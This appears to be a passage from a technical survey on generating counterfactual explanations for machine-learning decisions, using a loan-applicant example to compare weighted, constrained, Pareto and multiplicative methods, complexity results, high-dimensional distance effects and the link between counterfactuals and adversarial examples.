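| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.78 | 4.66 | A |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.13 | 8.00 | 10.76 | 8.66 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 6.50 | 6.25 | 6.08 | 2.66 | D |

Each candidate wins under some pair of weights. Setting a to 1 treats one more changed feature as exactly as bad as one more unit of distance. The data cannot be used to check this, so the choice of weights is a judgement about what matters. The weights can also have unintended effects. B wins only if b is above 1 and a is above 2.5b − 1.41, so a bank that set a to 1 would never suggest paying off debt without also getting a raise, whatever value it chose for b.

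### Adding the scores

Wachter and colleagues put a weight, λ, on the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and raise λ until the gap is small enough. They run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Suppose the output is the applicant's score, the target is 20 and the distance is L1. The best income is 45 when λ is 0.01, 49.5 when λ is 0.1 and 49.95 when λ is 1. It falls short of 50 by 0.05/λ, so the shortfall shrinks as λ rises but never disappears. Raising λ in this way puts validity first, up to whatever tolerance the company accepts, rather than balancing it against distance.

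A large λ makes the search harder, though. With λ at 5, the best income is within 0.01 of the boundary. But the original application, which is 10 points short, has a penalty of 500, while candidate A's distance is 1. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* describes the result as a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary, which is notoriously difficult for optimisation methods.

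Mothilal and colleagues add a third term, so that the search minimises

average validity loss + 0.5 × average distance − 1 × diversity

where diversity is the determinant described earlier. They start from k random inputs, adjust them all together by gradient descent, and deal with sparsity afterwards by restoring small changes. They chose the weights 0.5 and 1 by trying different values and comparing the diversity and proximity of the results.

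They then used the same weights for everyone, because they were concerned about giving people counterfactuals produced with different settings. That is a reasonable concern about equal treatment, but somebody who wants one easy option gets the same balance between closeness and diversity as somebody who wants five different ones. Users can limit the range of a feature or give it a weight, but those settings don't change that balance.

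*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* points out that weights are hard to choose when the criteria have different scales. Weighted sums also miss some Pareto-optimal candidates, which never have the lowest total whatever the weights.

Suppose the search also finds candidate E, with an income of 54 and a debt of 13. E changes two features and is 1.49 from the original and 1.85 from the centre. It is Pareto-optimal among the five candidates and may be an attractive compromise. It scores 28, so it would remain valid if the threshold rose to 25, and it is little more than half as far from the original as D.

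But two thirds of C's scores plus one third of D's gives a distance of 1.41, two changed features and a distance from the centre of 1.77, which is at least as good as E on every criterion. For any weights, the same average of C's and D's totals is therefore no higher than E's total. C's and D's totals can't both be higher than their average, so either C or D always does at least as well as E.

### Setting limits and priorities

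A limit can select E. If the bank asks for the closest candidate no more than 1.9 from the centre, only D and E qualify, and E is closer. The same method can select any Pareto-optimal candidate if the bank sets the limits on the other criteria at that candidate's own scores. No closer candidate can meet those limits, because it would then beat a Pareto-optimal one.

Integer programming can enforce such limits exactly and rule out inputs that make no sense. In one credit dataset, the feature for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or one of three codes, such as −7 for "condition not met". The codes are labels, so a change from −7 to −8 is not a change of one month. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* gives each code its own binary variable, adds another for ordinary numbers, and requires exactly one of these variables to equal 1. Without that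 rule, a search could return an input with several codes at once, which no real person could have.

Němeček and colleagues compared requiring a minimum plausibility with weighting plausibility in the objective. One version of their integer programme found the closest counterfactual whose log-likelihood was at least the median for the training data. The other set no minimum and minimised distance − 0.1 × log-likelihood. In the table, distance is the L1 distance divided by MAD, and a lower negative log-likelihood means a more plausible counterfactual.

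| Dataset | Version | Success rate | Distance | Features changed | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | Floor | 60% | 11.0 | 4.4 | 18.3 |
| | Weight | 100% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Census income | Floor | 91% | 9.7 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| | Weight | 100% | 5.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| German credit | Floor | 99% | 4.4 | 2.1 | 29.9 |
| | Weight | 99% | 4.4 | 2.3 | 28.8 |

On Give Me Some Credit, the floor made the counterfactuals much more plausible but almost twice as distant. For 40% of people, the solver ran out of time without finding a counterfactual, though one may still have existed. The floor was also strict, since it was set at the median and half of the real people in the training data fall below that. The weight of 0.1 was too weak on the census data, where it did no better than the 17.8 scored by a version that ignored likelihood during the search. The researchers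 chose both settings themselves, and neither obviously gives the right amount of plausibility.

The bank can also rank the criteria, which the scorecard paper calls the hierarchical or lexicographic approach. It optimises the most important criterion first and then the next, without letting the first get worse by more than a set amount. If distance comes first with no allowance, the loan applicant gets C. If the bank allows 30% more than the smallest distance, the distance limit is 1.01. A then also qualifies, and the bank chooses it because it changes only one feature. This method takes longer than a weighted sum because it needs a separate optimisation for each criterion.

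How criteria are combined can matter as much as which criteria are used. Laugel and colleagues explained one case from each of two datasets using the same two criteria, closeness and data density. They tried optimising a weighted sum of the two, each criterion with a limit on the other, and each criterion alone, and got counterfactuals scattered across the data. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers also found that authors rarely justify the way they combine criteria.

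### Searching for the whole Pareto front

Instead of settling the trade-off in advance, a search can look for every Pareto-optimal candidate, a set known as the Pareto front. Dandl and colleagues introduced an evolutionary search of this kind in 2020, called MOC. It has four criteria: how far the prediction is from the desired range, the Gower distance from the original, the number of features changed, and the distance to the nearest real cases. The search goes through these steps:

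1. Create a population of random inputs and reset some of their features to the original values.
2. Rank the inputs by whether others beat them on all four criteria, and favour those with few similar inputs around them.
3. Combine and randomly alter the survivors, again resetting some features.
4. Repeat for a set number of generations, or until the front stops improving.
5. Return every input that no other has beaten in any generation.

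In step 2, MOC checks for similar inputs by comparing their feature values as well as their scores. In the loan example, an income of 52.5 with a debt of 15 has the same three scores as B in the first table, but one requires a raise and the other requires paying off debt. A search that compared only scores would treat them as duplicates.

Nobody has to set weights beforehand, and the user can compare the options once they are visible. However, validity is only one of the four criteria. The refused application itself has a distance of zero and no changed features, so no valid counterfactual can beat it on every criterion. MOC can penalise inputs whose predictions are too far from the target, but a final check for validity is still necessary. The front can also be large. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* states that genetic searches like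 this return tens to hundreds of options.

A more systematic search comes from de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*. It covers a grid of possible values for each feature and builds up changes one feature at a time, starting with the smallest. It keeps a candidate if the model approves it and an outlier detector accepts it. The search skips a whole branch of further changes in any of four situations:

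- A candidate it has already kept is at least as good on every criterion.
- The branch changes more features than the limit allows.
- Even the best remaining changes could not reach the approval threshold.
- The values chosen so far are already so unusual that no choice for the remaining features would help.

Suppose the search has set the applicant's income to 45 and debt can't fall below 14. The best possible score is then 45 − 28 = 17, so the search doesn't need to try any other value of debt. The best possible score is easy to calculate for a linear rule. For other models, the method estimates it using SHAP values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature. It replaces the contributions of the features it hasn't yet set with the largest ones seen in the data. Because the result is an estimate, the search may occasionally skip a branch that contains a solution.

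P²CE treats plausibility as a filter, and the result can depend on when the filtering happens. Of the original four candidates, only A and C are Pareto-optimal on L2 distance and number of features alone. If the detector rejects A, B and C because nobody in the data resembles them, filtering during the search leaves D, while filtering the finished front leaves no candidates.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested P²CE on German credit data, credit card defaults in Taiwan and the Adult census data, explaining 50 refusals for each model. The criteria were the average change in numerical features, the largest such change and the number of changed features. The main baseline was MAPOCAM, the earlier method they built on. The table gives results for a boosted-tree model and a neural network. Hypervolume measures how much a set of candidates covers of the range between the best and worst scores, and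 higher is better.

| Dataset and model | Hypervolume: MAPOCAM | Hypervolume: P²CE | Outliers: MAPOCAM | Outliers: P²CE | Seconds: MAPOCAM | Seconds: P²CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, trees | 0.53 | 0.52 | 4% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Taiwan, trees | 0.65 | 0.64 | 13% | 6% | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Adult, trees | 0.58 | 0.48 | 14% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| German, network | 0.45 | 0.44 | 14% | 5% | 49.6 | 9.3 |
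| Taiwan, network | 0.41 | 0.39 | 11% | 1% | 118.5 | 0.8 |
| Adult, network | 0.42 | 0.40 | 58% | 11% | 6.2 | 2.3 |

P²CE always had a lower hypervolume than MAPOCAM, usually by very little. Some gap is inevitable because P²CE rejects outliers that MAPOCAM can keep. But P²CE produced fewer outliers in five of the six tests and was usually much faster. The results may overstate its advantage on outliers, because the detector used for the evaluation was a stronger version of the one inside P²CE, though fitted to different data.

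The other baseline was a genetic version of DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' method. It was faster than P²CE in five of the six tests, but its hypervolume was only 0.24 to 0.41, and 20% to 93% of its counterfactuals were outliers. The hypervolume comparison is somewhat unfair because DiCE is designed for variety and returned only four counterfactuals per person.

The options on a Pareto front can all require the same change. In one example from the study, P²CE found three options for an unmarried person working 30 hours a week, and all three required getting married. The first also added six working hours and a capital gain of $7,520, the second raised the hours to 52, and the third added a degree. These options make different trade-offs between the criteria, but none would help someone who wants to stay single.

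### Multiplying the scores

Multiplication gives each criterion a veto, because a score of zero on any one makes the whole product zero. This is the idea behind the reward that Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, use to train a neural network:

reward = validity^λv × closeness^λd × plausibility^λp × sparsity^λs

Every score lies between 0 and 1, and the exponents act as weights. Closeness is e^(−distance). Sparsity is 1 if at most one feature changes, and each further change divides it by e, about 2.72. The network starts from the original case, selects a feature and a new value for it, and repeats this until it outputs a stop action. Training makes it produce high-reward counterfactuals more often than low-reward ones. At each step, the method can block changes to fixed features or changes in an impossible direction, and users can add such rules later without retraining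 the network.

In practice, the veto on invalid candidates is weak. With two classes and the margin used for most of the datasets, the validity score is 2p − 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1, where p is the model's probability for the desired class, so the score reaches zero only when p is 0.05 or less. The researchers made the score gradual so that the network could learn from near misses.

In the loan example, the original application has a p of 0.27 and so a validity score of 0.44. If the reward counts only validity and L1 distance, with the paper's usual exponents of 1 and 0.4, it is 0.44 for the original application, 0.60 for A and 0.22 for D. Leaving the application unchanged therefore gets twice the reward of D, which is a valid counterfactual. CounterFlowNet deals with this by discarding the remaining invalid candidates after generating them.

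Multiplication is also closer to addition than it looks. Because closeness and sparsity are exponentials, multiplying them adds their exponents:

closeness^0.4 × sparsity^0.8 = e^−(0.4 × distance + 0.8 × extra features changed)

Among candidates with equal validity and plausibility scores, the one with the lowest weighted sum gets the highest reward. The method samples several candidates instead of searching only for the best, so it can still return some that minimising a weighted sum would never find.

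Furman and colleagues ran two sets of tests, covering eight datasets in all. In the first, they divided numerical features into four bins and switched off the closeness and plausibility terms. CounterFlowNet scored highest on the main measure, the harmonic mean of sparsity and diversity, on all four datasets. On German credit it scored 51.7%, compared with 46.4% for L2C, another trained generator. But L2C's counterfactuals were always valid, while CounterFlowNet's validity was slightly below 100% on three datasets. A random-search version of DiCE produced sparser counterfactuals than CounterFlowNet on all four datasets, and a genetic version produced more diverse ones on two.

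Using the harmonic mean treats sparsity and diversity as equally important. It penalises a method that does very well on one and badly on the other, even though high sparsity can make low diversity unavoidable. On the German credit dataset, the random version of DiCE left 88.2% of features unchanged, so by the bound in the section on diversity, its diversity score could not have exceeded 23.5%. It scored 15.3%.

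The second set of tests used all four terms and kept the numerical features continuous for the models and the baselines. The table compares CounterFlowNet with a version of DiCE that searches among real cases. Lower is better in every column except diversity.

| Dataset | Method | Numerical distance | Categorical features changed | Outlier score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | DiCE | 0.44 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
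| | CounterFlowNet | 0.19 | 27% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Bank marketing | DiCE | 0.61 | 7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| | CounterFlowNet | 0.25 | 23% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Credit card default | DiCE | 0.31 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| | CounterFlowNet | 0.12 | 26% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 0.26 | 4% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | CounterFlowNet | 0.12 | 63% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| LendingClub | DiCE | 0.82 | 19% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
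| | CounterFlowNet | 0.56 | 41% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

CounterFlowNet made smaller numerical changes than any baseline and produced more diverse counterfactuals than DiCE, but it changed many more categorical values and its counterfactuals were less typical of the data. DiCoFlex, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, was more diverse than CounterFlowNet on every dataset, with scores from 0.33 to 0.51. CounterFlowNet's validity was also lower than the baselines' on credit card default (96%) and LendingClub (94%). The tests used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

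Some of the paper's examples are strange. One turns an unmarried man of 25 into a man whose family role is "wife". Another changes a borrower's age from 45 to 21. A third lowers a person's predicted risk by adding several late payments, which may be due more to the model than to the search. A high combined score did not prevent any of these examples, though rules against impossible changes would have blocked the drop in age.

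### Choosing from many candidates afterwards

The last approach leaves existing methods as they are and chooses among their results. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* combines nine methods, including DiCE, *FACE* and Growing Spheres. Its criteria are the distance from the original, the average distance to the nearest real cases, and the share of those cases that the model puts in the desired class. For one person in the Adult data, the procedure was:

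1. Run all nine methods, which gave 82 candidates.
2. Remove the 5 that were invalid, then the 18 that changed race, sex or native country.
3. Keep only the Pareto-optimal candidates, which left 13 of the 59.
4. Put the criteria on a common scale and combine the best value of each into an imaginary "ideal point".
5. Choose the candidate nearest to that point.

The winning counterfactual changed only one feature, raising the person's capital gains from $0 to $17,327. This is a compromise between the criteria, but few people could act on it.

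The method doesn't require anyone to set weights, because its designers think people would struggle to estimate them. But the scaling and the final distance still determine how the criteria are traded off. For candidates A to D and the three criteria in the first table, the ideal point has a distance of 0.78, one changed feature and a distance of 0 from the centre. If each criterion is scaled by its range among the candidates, B is nearest to the ideal point by L2 distance and A is nearest by L1. Removing D, which is not the nearest by either distance, changes the ranges and makes B the nearest by L1 as well. The paper acknowledges that its L1 version is equivalent to adding up the scaled scores with equal weights.

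The researchers tested the approach on four datasets using seven quality measures. The approach found an actionable counterfactual for every person. It was rarely the best on the other five measures, but it had the best average rank across all seven on every dataset, and choosing at random from the same nine methods did worse. The researchers also simulated users with 136 different sets of weights. On the Adult data, the selected counterfactual was the best choice for about 85% of these users. On a credit dataset from FICO, *FACE* was better for many of the simulated users, although it found actionable counterfactuals for only 3% of the people in that dataset.

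These results show that the selected counterfactuals are good compromises on the measures used. The simulation is weaker evidence about real preferences, because the simulated users' choices depended only on the three criteria the method already balanced.

### What the applicant can see

In all these studies, the researchers chose the criteria and set most of the weights, limits and scales. In practice, a lender or its software supplier would probably do this, and the applicant normally sees only the counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues warn that people without technical training may not realise that a weighted sum guarantees none of its criteria. They could reasonably assume, for example, that a suggestion respects cause and effect when the search has partly sacrificed this to find a smaller change.

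Limits are easier to disclose than weights, because an applicant can understand and challenge "We looked for the smallest change to a single item in your application" but not "We gave sparsity a weight of 0.8". A Pareto front gives applicants the most control, but only if they can tell how the options differ. The bank could label A as the smallest change to one item, B as the option that needs no raise and D as the one most like its approved customers, and let the applicant decide which matters most.

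## Why generation is hard when there are many features

If a model used only income and debt, a bank could plot the applicant and the decision boundary on paper and see the closest counterfactual. But a typical credit dataset has about 20 features, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Extra features multiply the combinations that a search may have to check. They also let many tiny changes add up to a different decision, and they make distance less useful for telling realistic cases from unrealistic ones.

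### Too many combinations to check

There are 1,140 ways to choose three features to change out of 20, and about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100. The search must also pick new values for the chosen features. De Oliveira and colleagues note that ten values per feature give 10^d candidates for d features. The table assumes ten values per feature and a computer that checks a million candidates per second.

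| Features | Number changed | Sets of features | Candidates | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | 831,060 | Under a second |
| 100 | 5 | 75,287,520 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 51 days |
| 20 | Any number | 1,048,576 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

Limiting the number of changes therefore makes the search far shorter.

Good searches skip most candidates, so the number of features doesn't reliably predict how long they take. De Oliveira and colleagues tested MAPOCAM, the method they built on, on linear models, allowing at most three changes. It averaged 16 seconds on German credit data with 21 changeable features, but 59 seconds on Taiwanese credit card data with only 10. The Taiwanese features probably had more possible values.

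### When no shortcut is known

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

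Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding a smallest or nearest counterfactual is NP-hard when the features are yes/no and the classifier can be any Boolean formula (a statement built from "and", "or" and "not"). Finding any counterfactual at all is also NP-hard. If the formula refuses an applicant, a counterfactual is a set of answers that makes the formula true, and finding such answers is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. The search is still hard even though Amgoud and Cooper's definition of a classifier guarantees that a counterfactual exists.

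In other cases it is easy to find a counterfactual but hard to find the smallest. Suppose a bank approves applicants who meet every rule on a long list, and each rule requires at least one of two things, such as "a guarantor or a savings account" or "a savings account or a permanent job". An applicant with none of these things would be approved if they got all of them, but finding the fewest things that satisfy every rule is an NP-hard problem known as vertex cover.

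*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses vertex cover to prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard for neural networks with yes/no inputs, even if they have only a few layers. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If a unit adds n inputs and subtracts n − 1, its output is 1 when every input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it works as an "and". Other units can work as "or" and "not", so a network can contain the bank's whole list of rules.

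The same paper gives fast methods for two simpler kinds of model. For a linear score with yes/no features, the search ranks the possible changes by how many points each would add, then makes them in that order until the decision switches. For a decision tree, in which each path of questions ends in a decision, the search can check every path that ends in approval and count the answers that differ from the applicant's. The path with the fewest differences gives the smallest change. A tree with 500 paths needs at most 500 counts, however many features the data have.

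Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect results like these from the literature in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. The table shows some of them. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin.

| Model | Closest counterfactual | Closest plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast method known | NP-hard |
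| Decision diagram | Fast method known | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard | No known result |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the plausibility test is itself a neural network. The bank's score may be linear, but a network that screens out unusual applicants could contain something as difficult as the list of rules. Finding a counterfactual that is both close and plausible can therefore be hard, even when a linear model makes it easy to find a close one.

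### Settling for a good approximation

Artelt and colleagues prove that a nearly closest counterfactual, which might be enough for a bank, can be just as hard to find in the worst case as the closest one. They study the formula that adds a weighted distance to a penalty for missing the target. They apply it to models with yes/no features, namely small neural networks, ensembles of trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each case the majority decision of its k most similar past cases. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial.

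The factor can be so large because the total includes the full penalty for failing to find a valid counterfactual, which can be far larger than any distance. The theorem therefore mostly concerns the difficulty of finding a valid counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues also cite an earlier result about distance itself. For a neural network with n neurons, no fast method can guarantee an L1 distance within about ln n times the smallest possible. With 1,000 neurons, this factor is 6.9, so if a raise of 10 were enough, no fast method could guarantee a suggested raise below about 69.

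All these results concern the hardest cases, so a model trained on real repayment records may be much easier to search. Most of them also assume yes/no or categorical features. Artelt and colleagues report that continuous features are largely unexplored and that they found no results for counterfactuals that respect cause and effect. They recommend seeking good-enough explanations and studying how methods perform on average.

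For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the difficulty of finding the closest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is easy under L2 distance for a fixed k, but NP-hard under L1. With k = 1 and L2 distance, a straight boundary separates the points closer to one past case from those closer to another. The points that take their decision from a particular approved applicant therefore form a region with flat sides, and the nearest point in such a region is easy to find. An algorithm can do this for each approved applicant and keep the closest result. Under L1 the boundaries bend, so this method fails. L1 is harder here even though it makes linear models easy to search and often gives sparse counterfactuals.

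The problem is also NP-hard with yes/no features, but general-purpose solvers could still handle practical examples. In images of handwritten digits with 784 black or white pixels, the smallest change that turned a 4 into a 9 for a classifier with k = 1 was 13 pixels. There are about 6 × 10²⁷ sets of 13 pixels, yet the solvers handled datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes.

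### Many tiny changes

Black-and-white pixels can only flip completely. Pixels with shades of grey can change very slightly, and this makes the closest counterfactual look quite different.

Suppose a linear score adds up d features, each with a weight of 1, and a case needs 10 more points. As with candidate C, the closest counterfactual by L2 distance spreads the change over every feature. Each one rises by 10/d, and the distance is

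√(d × (10/d)²) = 10/√d

| Features | Change in each | L2 distance | L2 distance if only one feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.07 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

The L1 distance is 10 in every case.

Now let the 10,000 features be the pixels of an image 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. A change of 0.001 in each pixel is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale, so nobody could see it. (An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a step, but raising 2,550 of the pixels by one step each would have the same effect.) No single pixel can change by 10, because brightness stops at 1. A total change of 10 needs at least ten pixels, and ten are enough only if each goes all the way from black to white.

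The closest counterfactual therefore looks identical to the original image but gets a different label, which makes it an adversarial example. Neural networks often behave almost linearly over such small changes.

Wachter and colleagues call adversarial examples counterfactuals "by a different name". They cite DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, which is also the definition of the closest counterfactual. They attribute part of the problem to the choice of distance, since most attacks favour small changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. But choosing a distance that favours sparse changes isn't a complete solution, because another attack they cite fools neural networks by changing a single pixel.

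### Are adversarial examples a different kind of thing?

Altmeyer and colleagues describe two positions on how counterfactuals relate to adversarial examples. In 2022, Freiesleben argued that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model gets wrong. The same year, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent under certain conditions. Altmeyer and colleagues instead distinguish them by the size of the change. In their training procedure, an altered input counts as adversarial if no single feature has moved by more than a small fixed amount.

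Freiesleben's test works well for images but is much harder to apply to loans. If someone adds faint noise to a 4 and the model classifies it as a 9, anyone can see the model is wrong. If someone closes the top of the 4 with a pen stroke, it may really have become a 9. In the loan case, Candidate A would be an adversarial example if a person earning 50 and owing 15 wouldn't repay, but the bank can't tell because it has hardly any past applicants like that.

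A test based on size avoids this problem but misclassifies some cases. Brightening one pixel in the corner of an image of a 4 is a large change to that pixel, so the test would not count it as adversarial, even though the digit is still obviously a 4. The test would also wrongly count a small pay rise as adversarial, when it is a real change in someone's finances.

The two kinds of input differ in what they represent, so a search that uses only the model's output and a distance can't distinguish between them. Both correctly show how the model behaves. A developer looking for faults may learn more from the adversarial input, but it is useless to someone who wants to know what separates a 4 from a 9.

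One remedy is to train the model so that tiny changes no longer alter its prediction. Altmeyer and colleagues tested their counterfactual training on a greyscale version of the same handwritten digits. It brought the counterfactuals about 6% closer to real images of the desired digit. A second measure of realism, which compares the counterfactuals with the real images as groups, did not change significantly. When the top five and bottom five rows of pixels (280 of the 784 pixels) could not change, the counterfactuals were 35% further from the original images than under ordinary training.

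That increase may be an improvement. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute it to the ordinary network's vulnerability to adversarial changes, which are much smaller than plausible ones. For images, a very small distance can be a sign that the explanation is worthless.

### When everyone is about equally far away

One way to try to avoid adversarial examples is to require the counterfactual to resemble real cases. The simplest measures of resemblance rely on the counterfactual's nearest neighbours, which become less informative as features are added.

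Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) showed in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest case approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of features grows. In their experiments, this could happen with as few as 10 to 15 features.

The squared L2 distance between two people is a sum of d squared differences, one for each feature. If the features are independent and equally spread out, the average of this sum grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d, so the variation shrinks relative to the average. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 84% of the average with two features, 17% with 50 and 1.2% with 10,000.

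*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example with 10,000 random points and 50 such features. The average distance between two points is 2.87, and the median distance from a random point to its nearest neighbour is 1.97. With two features, these distances would be about 0.52 and 0.005. Going from two features to 50 therefore raises the median nearest-neighbour distance from about 1% of the average distance to 69%.

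The differences between distances need not disappear in absolute terms. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the theorem of Beyer and colleagues is about the gap between the nearest and farthest cases relative to the nearest distance. A small relative gap is still a problem for the Local Outlier Factor, which is a ratio of densities and is close to 1 for almost every case when all distances are similar.

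Extra features also make a single strange value harder to notice. Suppose the features are independent and a counterfactual is ordinary in every feature except one, where it is 5 standard deviations from the average. The table compares its distance from other people with an ordinary person's distance from them. Each figure is the square root of the average squared distance, in standard deviations.

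| Features | Ordinary person | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.29 | 165% |
| 20 | 6.32 | 8.00 | 26% |
| 100 | 14.14 | 14.97 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 141.42 | 141.51 | 0.06% |

The strange value is obvious with two features, but with 10,000 it adds only 24 to an average squared distance of 20,000. If the features follow normal distributions, that average varies among ordinary people with a standard deviation of 141, so an extra 24 would not stand out.

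### Real data have fewer directions

The standard reply is that real features are not independent. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove the converse of the 1999 theorem, for large enough samples. Distances even out only if their relative variance tends to zero, where

relative variance = variance of the squared distance / (average squared distance)²

For independent, normally distributed features, the relative variance is 2/d, which tends to zero as d grows. Suppose instead that every feature is the sum of one shared factor and its own noise, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. The relative variance then approaches 0.5 as features are added. Two people with different values of the shared factor differ on every feature, so they remain clearly further apart than two people with the same value.

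The amount of correlation matters more than the number of underlying factors. Durrant and Kabán give examples in which the number of factors grows without limit and the distances still don't even out. In their models, a key cause of distances evening out is having many features that contain only noise. A bank that added hundreds of irrelevant columns to its data could therefore make the distances even out again.

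Other work supports the reply. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many datasets with many features vary along far fewer directions, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers are still reasonably accurate on such data. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that distances are meaningful when they reflect the true structure behind noisy data, and finds that neighbours can be correct even when most of the distance is noise.

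This argument gives good support for using nearest neighbours to compare real people, but weaker support for using them to test plausibility, because a counterfactual may have only one or two strange values among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the dilution shown in the table still hides them. A test that predicts each feature from the others would do better, like the earlier comparison of A's debt with what people earning 50 typically owe.

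### Searching along realistic directions

If real cases vary along only a few directions, a search can move along those directions and ignore the rest. This is called latent-space search. It uses a generative model, often a variational autoencoder, whose decoder G turns a short code z into a full case. The search changes the code:

minimise λ × penalty(f(G(z)), y′) + d(x, G(z))

This is the usual sum of a penalty and a distance, with c = G(z). For an image of 784 pixels, the code z might contain only 20 numbers. The decoder usually can't produce faint noise all over an image, so the search can't return it.

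In the version of the loan example where applicants lie along a line, typical debt is 29 − 0.35 × income. Income alone can serve as the code because the decoder can compute the debt from it. Starting from the applicant's income of 40, the search raises the code to 45.9 and returns an income of 45.9 and a debt of 12.9. The search adjusts only one number, instead of the two in an ordinary search, and the answer is automatically typical of the data.

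However, the decoder reproduces only typical combinations of values. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 20 gets the same code as one who earns 40 and owes 15, so the decoder returns a debt of 15 for both, even before the search has changed anything. With many features, small errors like this can change every value slightly, so the result is no longer sparse.

Latent-space search can also miss changes that a person could make. Someone on a fixed salary needs candidate B, but no code produces B because it isn't on the line. Each part of a code usually affects several features, which makes it awkward to hold one feature fixed.

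The search can also be hard, even though it has fewer numbers to adjust. A linear score is easy to search directly, but f(G(z)) includes the decoder, which is a neural network, so a step-by-step search can get stuck in a poor solution.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared three ways of generating counterfactuals during training. They say the results of one, the latent-space method REVISE, depend on the quality of its autoencoder. They got the best results from ECCCo, which searches the features directly and favours inputs that the classifier itself associates strongly with the desired class. They also warn that a method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial ones. For example, a latent-space search might return a convincing 9 without revealing that the model would also classify a 4 with faint noise as a 9. That is reasonable for showing someone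 what a 9 looks like, but an auditor needs to know about the model's vulnerability to noise.

Text raises similar problems. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 200,000 possible one-word replacements and 10¹⁵ three-word replacements, most of them nonsense. A language model can serve as the decoder by proposing only fluent sentences, as in Polyjuice, a counterfactual generator introduced in 2021. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, adding Polyjuice's sentences to the training data made language models more robust on several tasks, but this doesn't measure how close, sparse or diverse the sentences are as explanations. The study in which language models wrote their own counterfactuals did measure validity and distance, but its cases had at most four features.

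### Searching for several counterfactuals at once

Searching for k counterfactuals over d features means choosing kd values. Four counterfactual loan offers with 20 features each require 80 values, and ten counterfactual images of 784 pixels each require 7,840.

Rewarding diversity also makes the problem non-convex, even for a linear model, because a point between two good solutions can be much worse than either. For example, {A, B} and {B, A} are equally good because they contain the same counterfactuals in a different order. Halfway between them, both counterfactuals have the same income, 45, and the same debt, 12.5. The results below use Mothilal and colleagues' weights of 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity, and lower totals are better.

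| Set | Score of each | Mean L1 distance | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20, 20 | 1.125 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| B, A | 20, 20 | 1.125 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| Halfway | 20, 20 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.56 |

The halfway set is just as valid and just as close, but it gives the applicant the same counterfactual twice, so a search has to choose one order or the other. Four different counterfactuals can be listed in 24 equally good orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. An exact search wastes time on these equivalent orders unless the programmer fixes one in advance.

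Listing every option can be hard even when finding one is easy. According to Artelt and colleagues' overview, this is true of monotonic models, in which raising a given feature always pushes the decision the same way. The bank's linear rule is monotonic. Decision trees have fast methods for both tasks.

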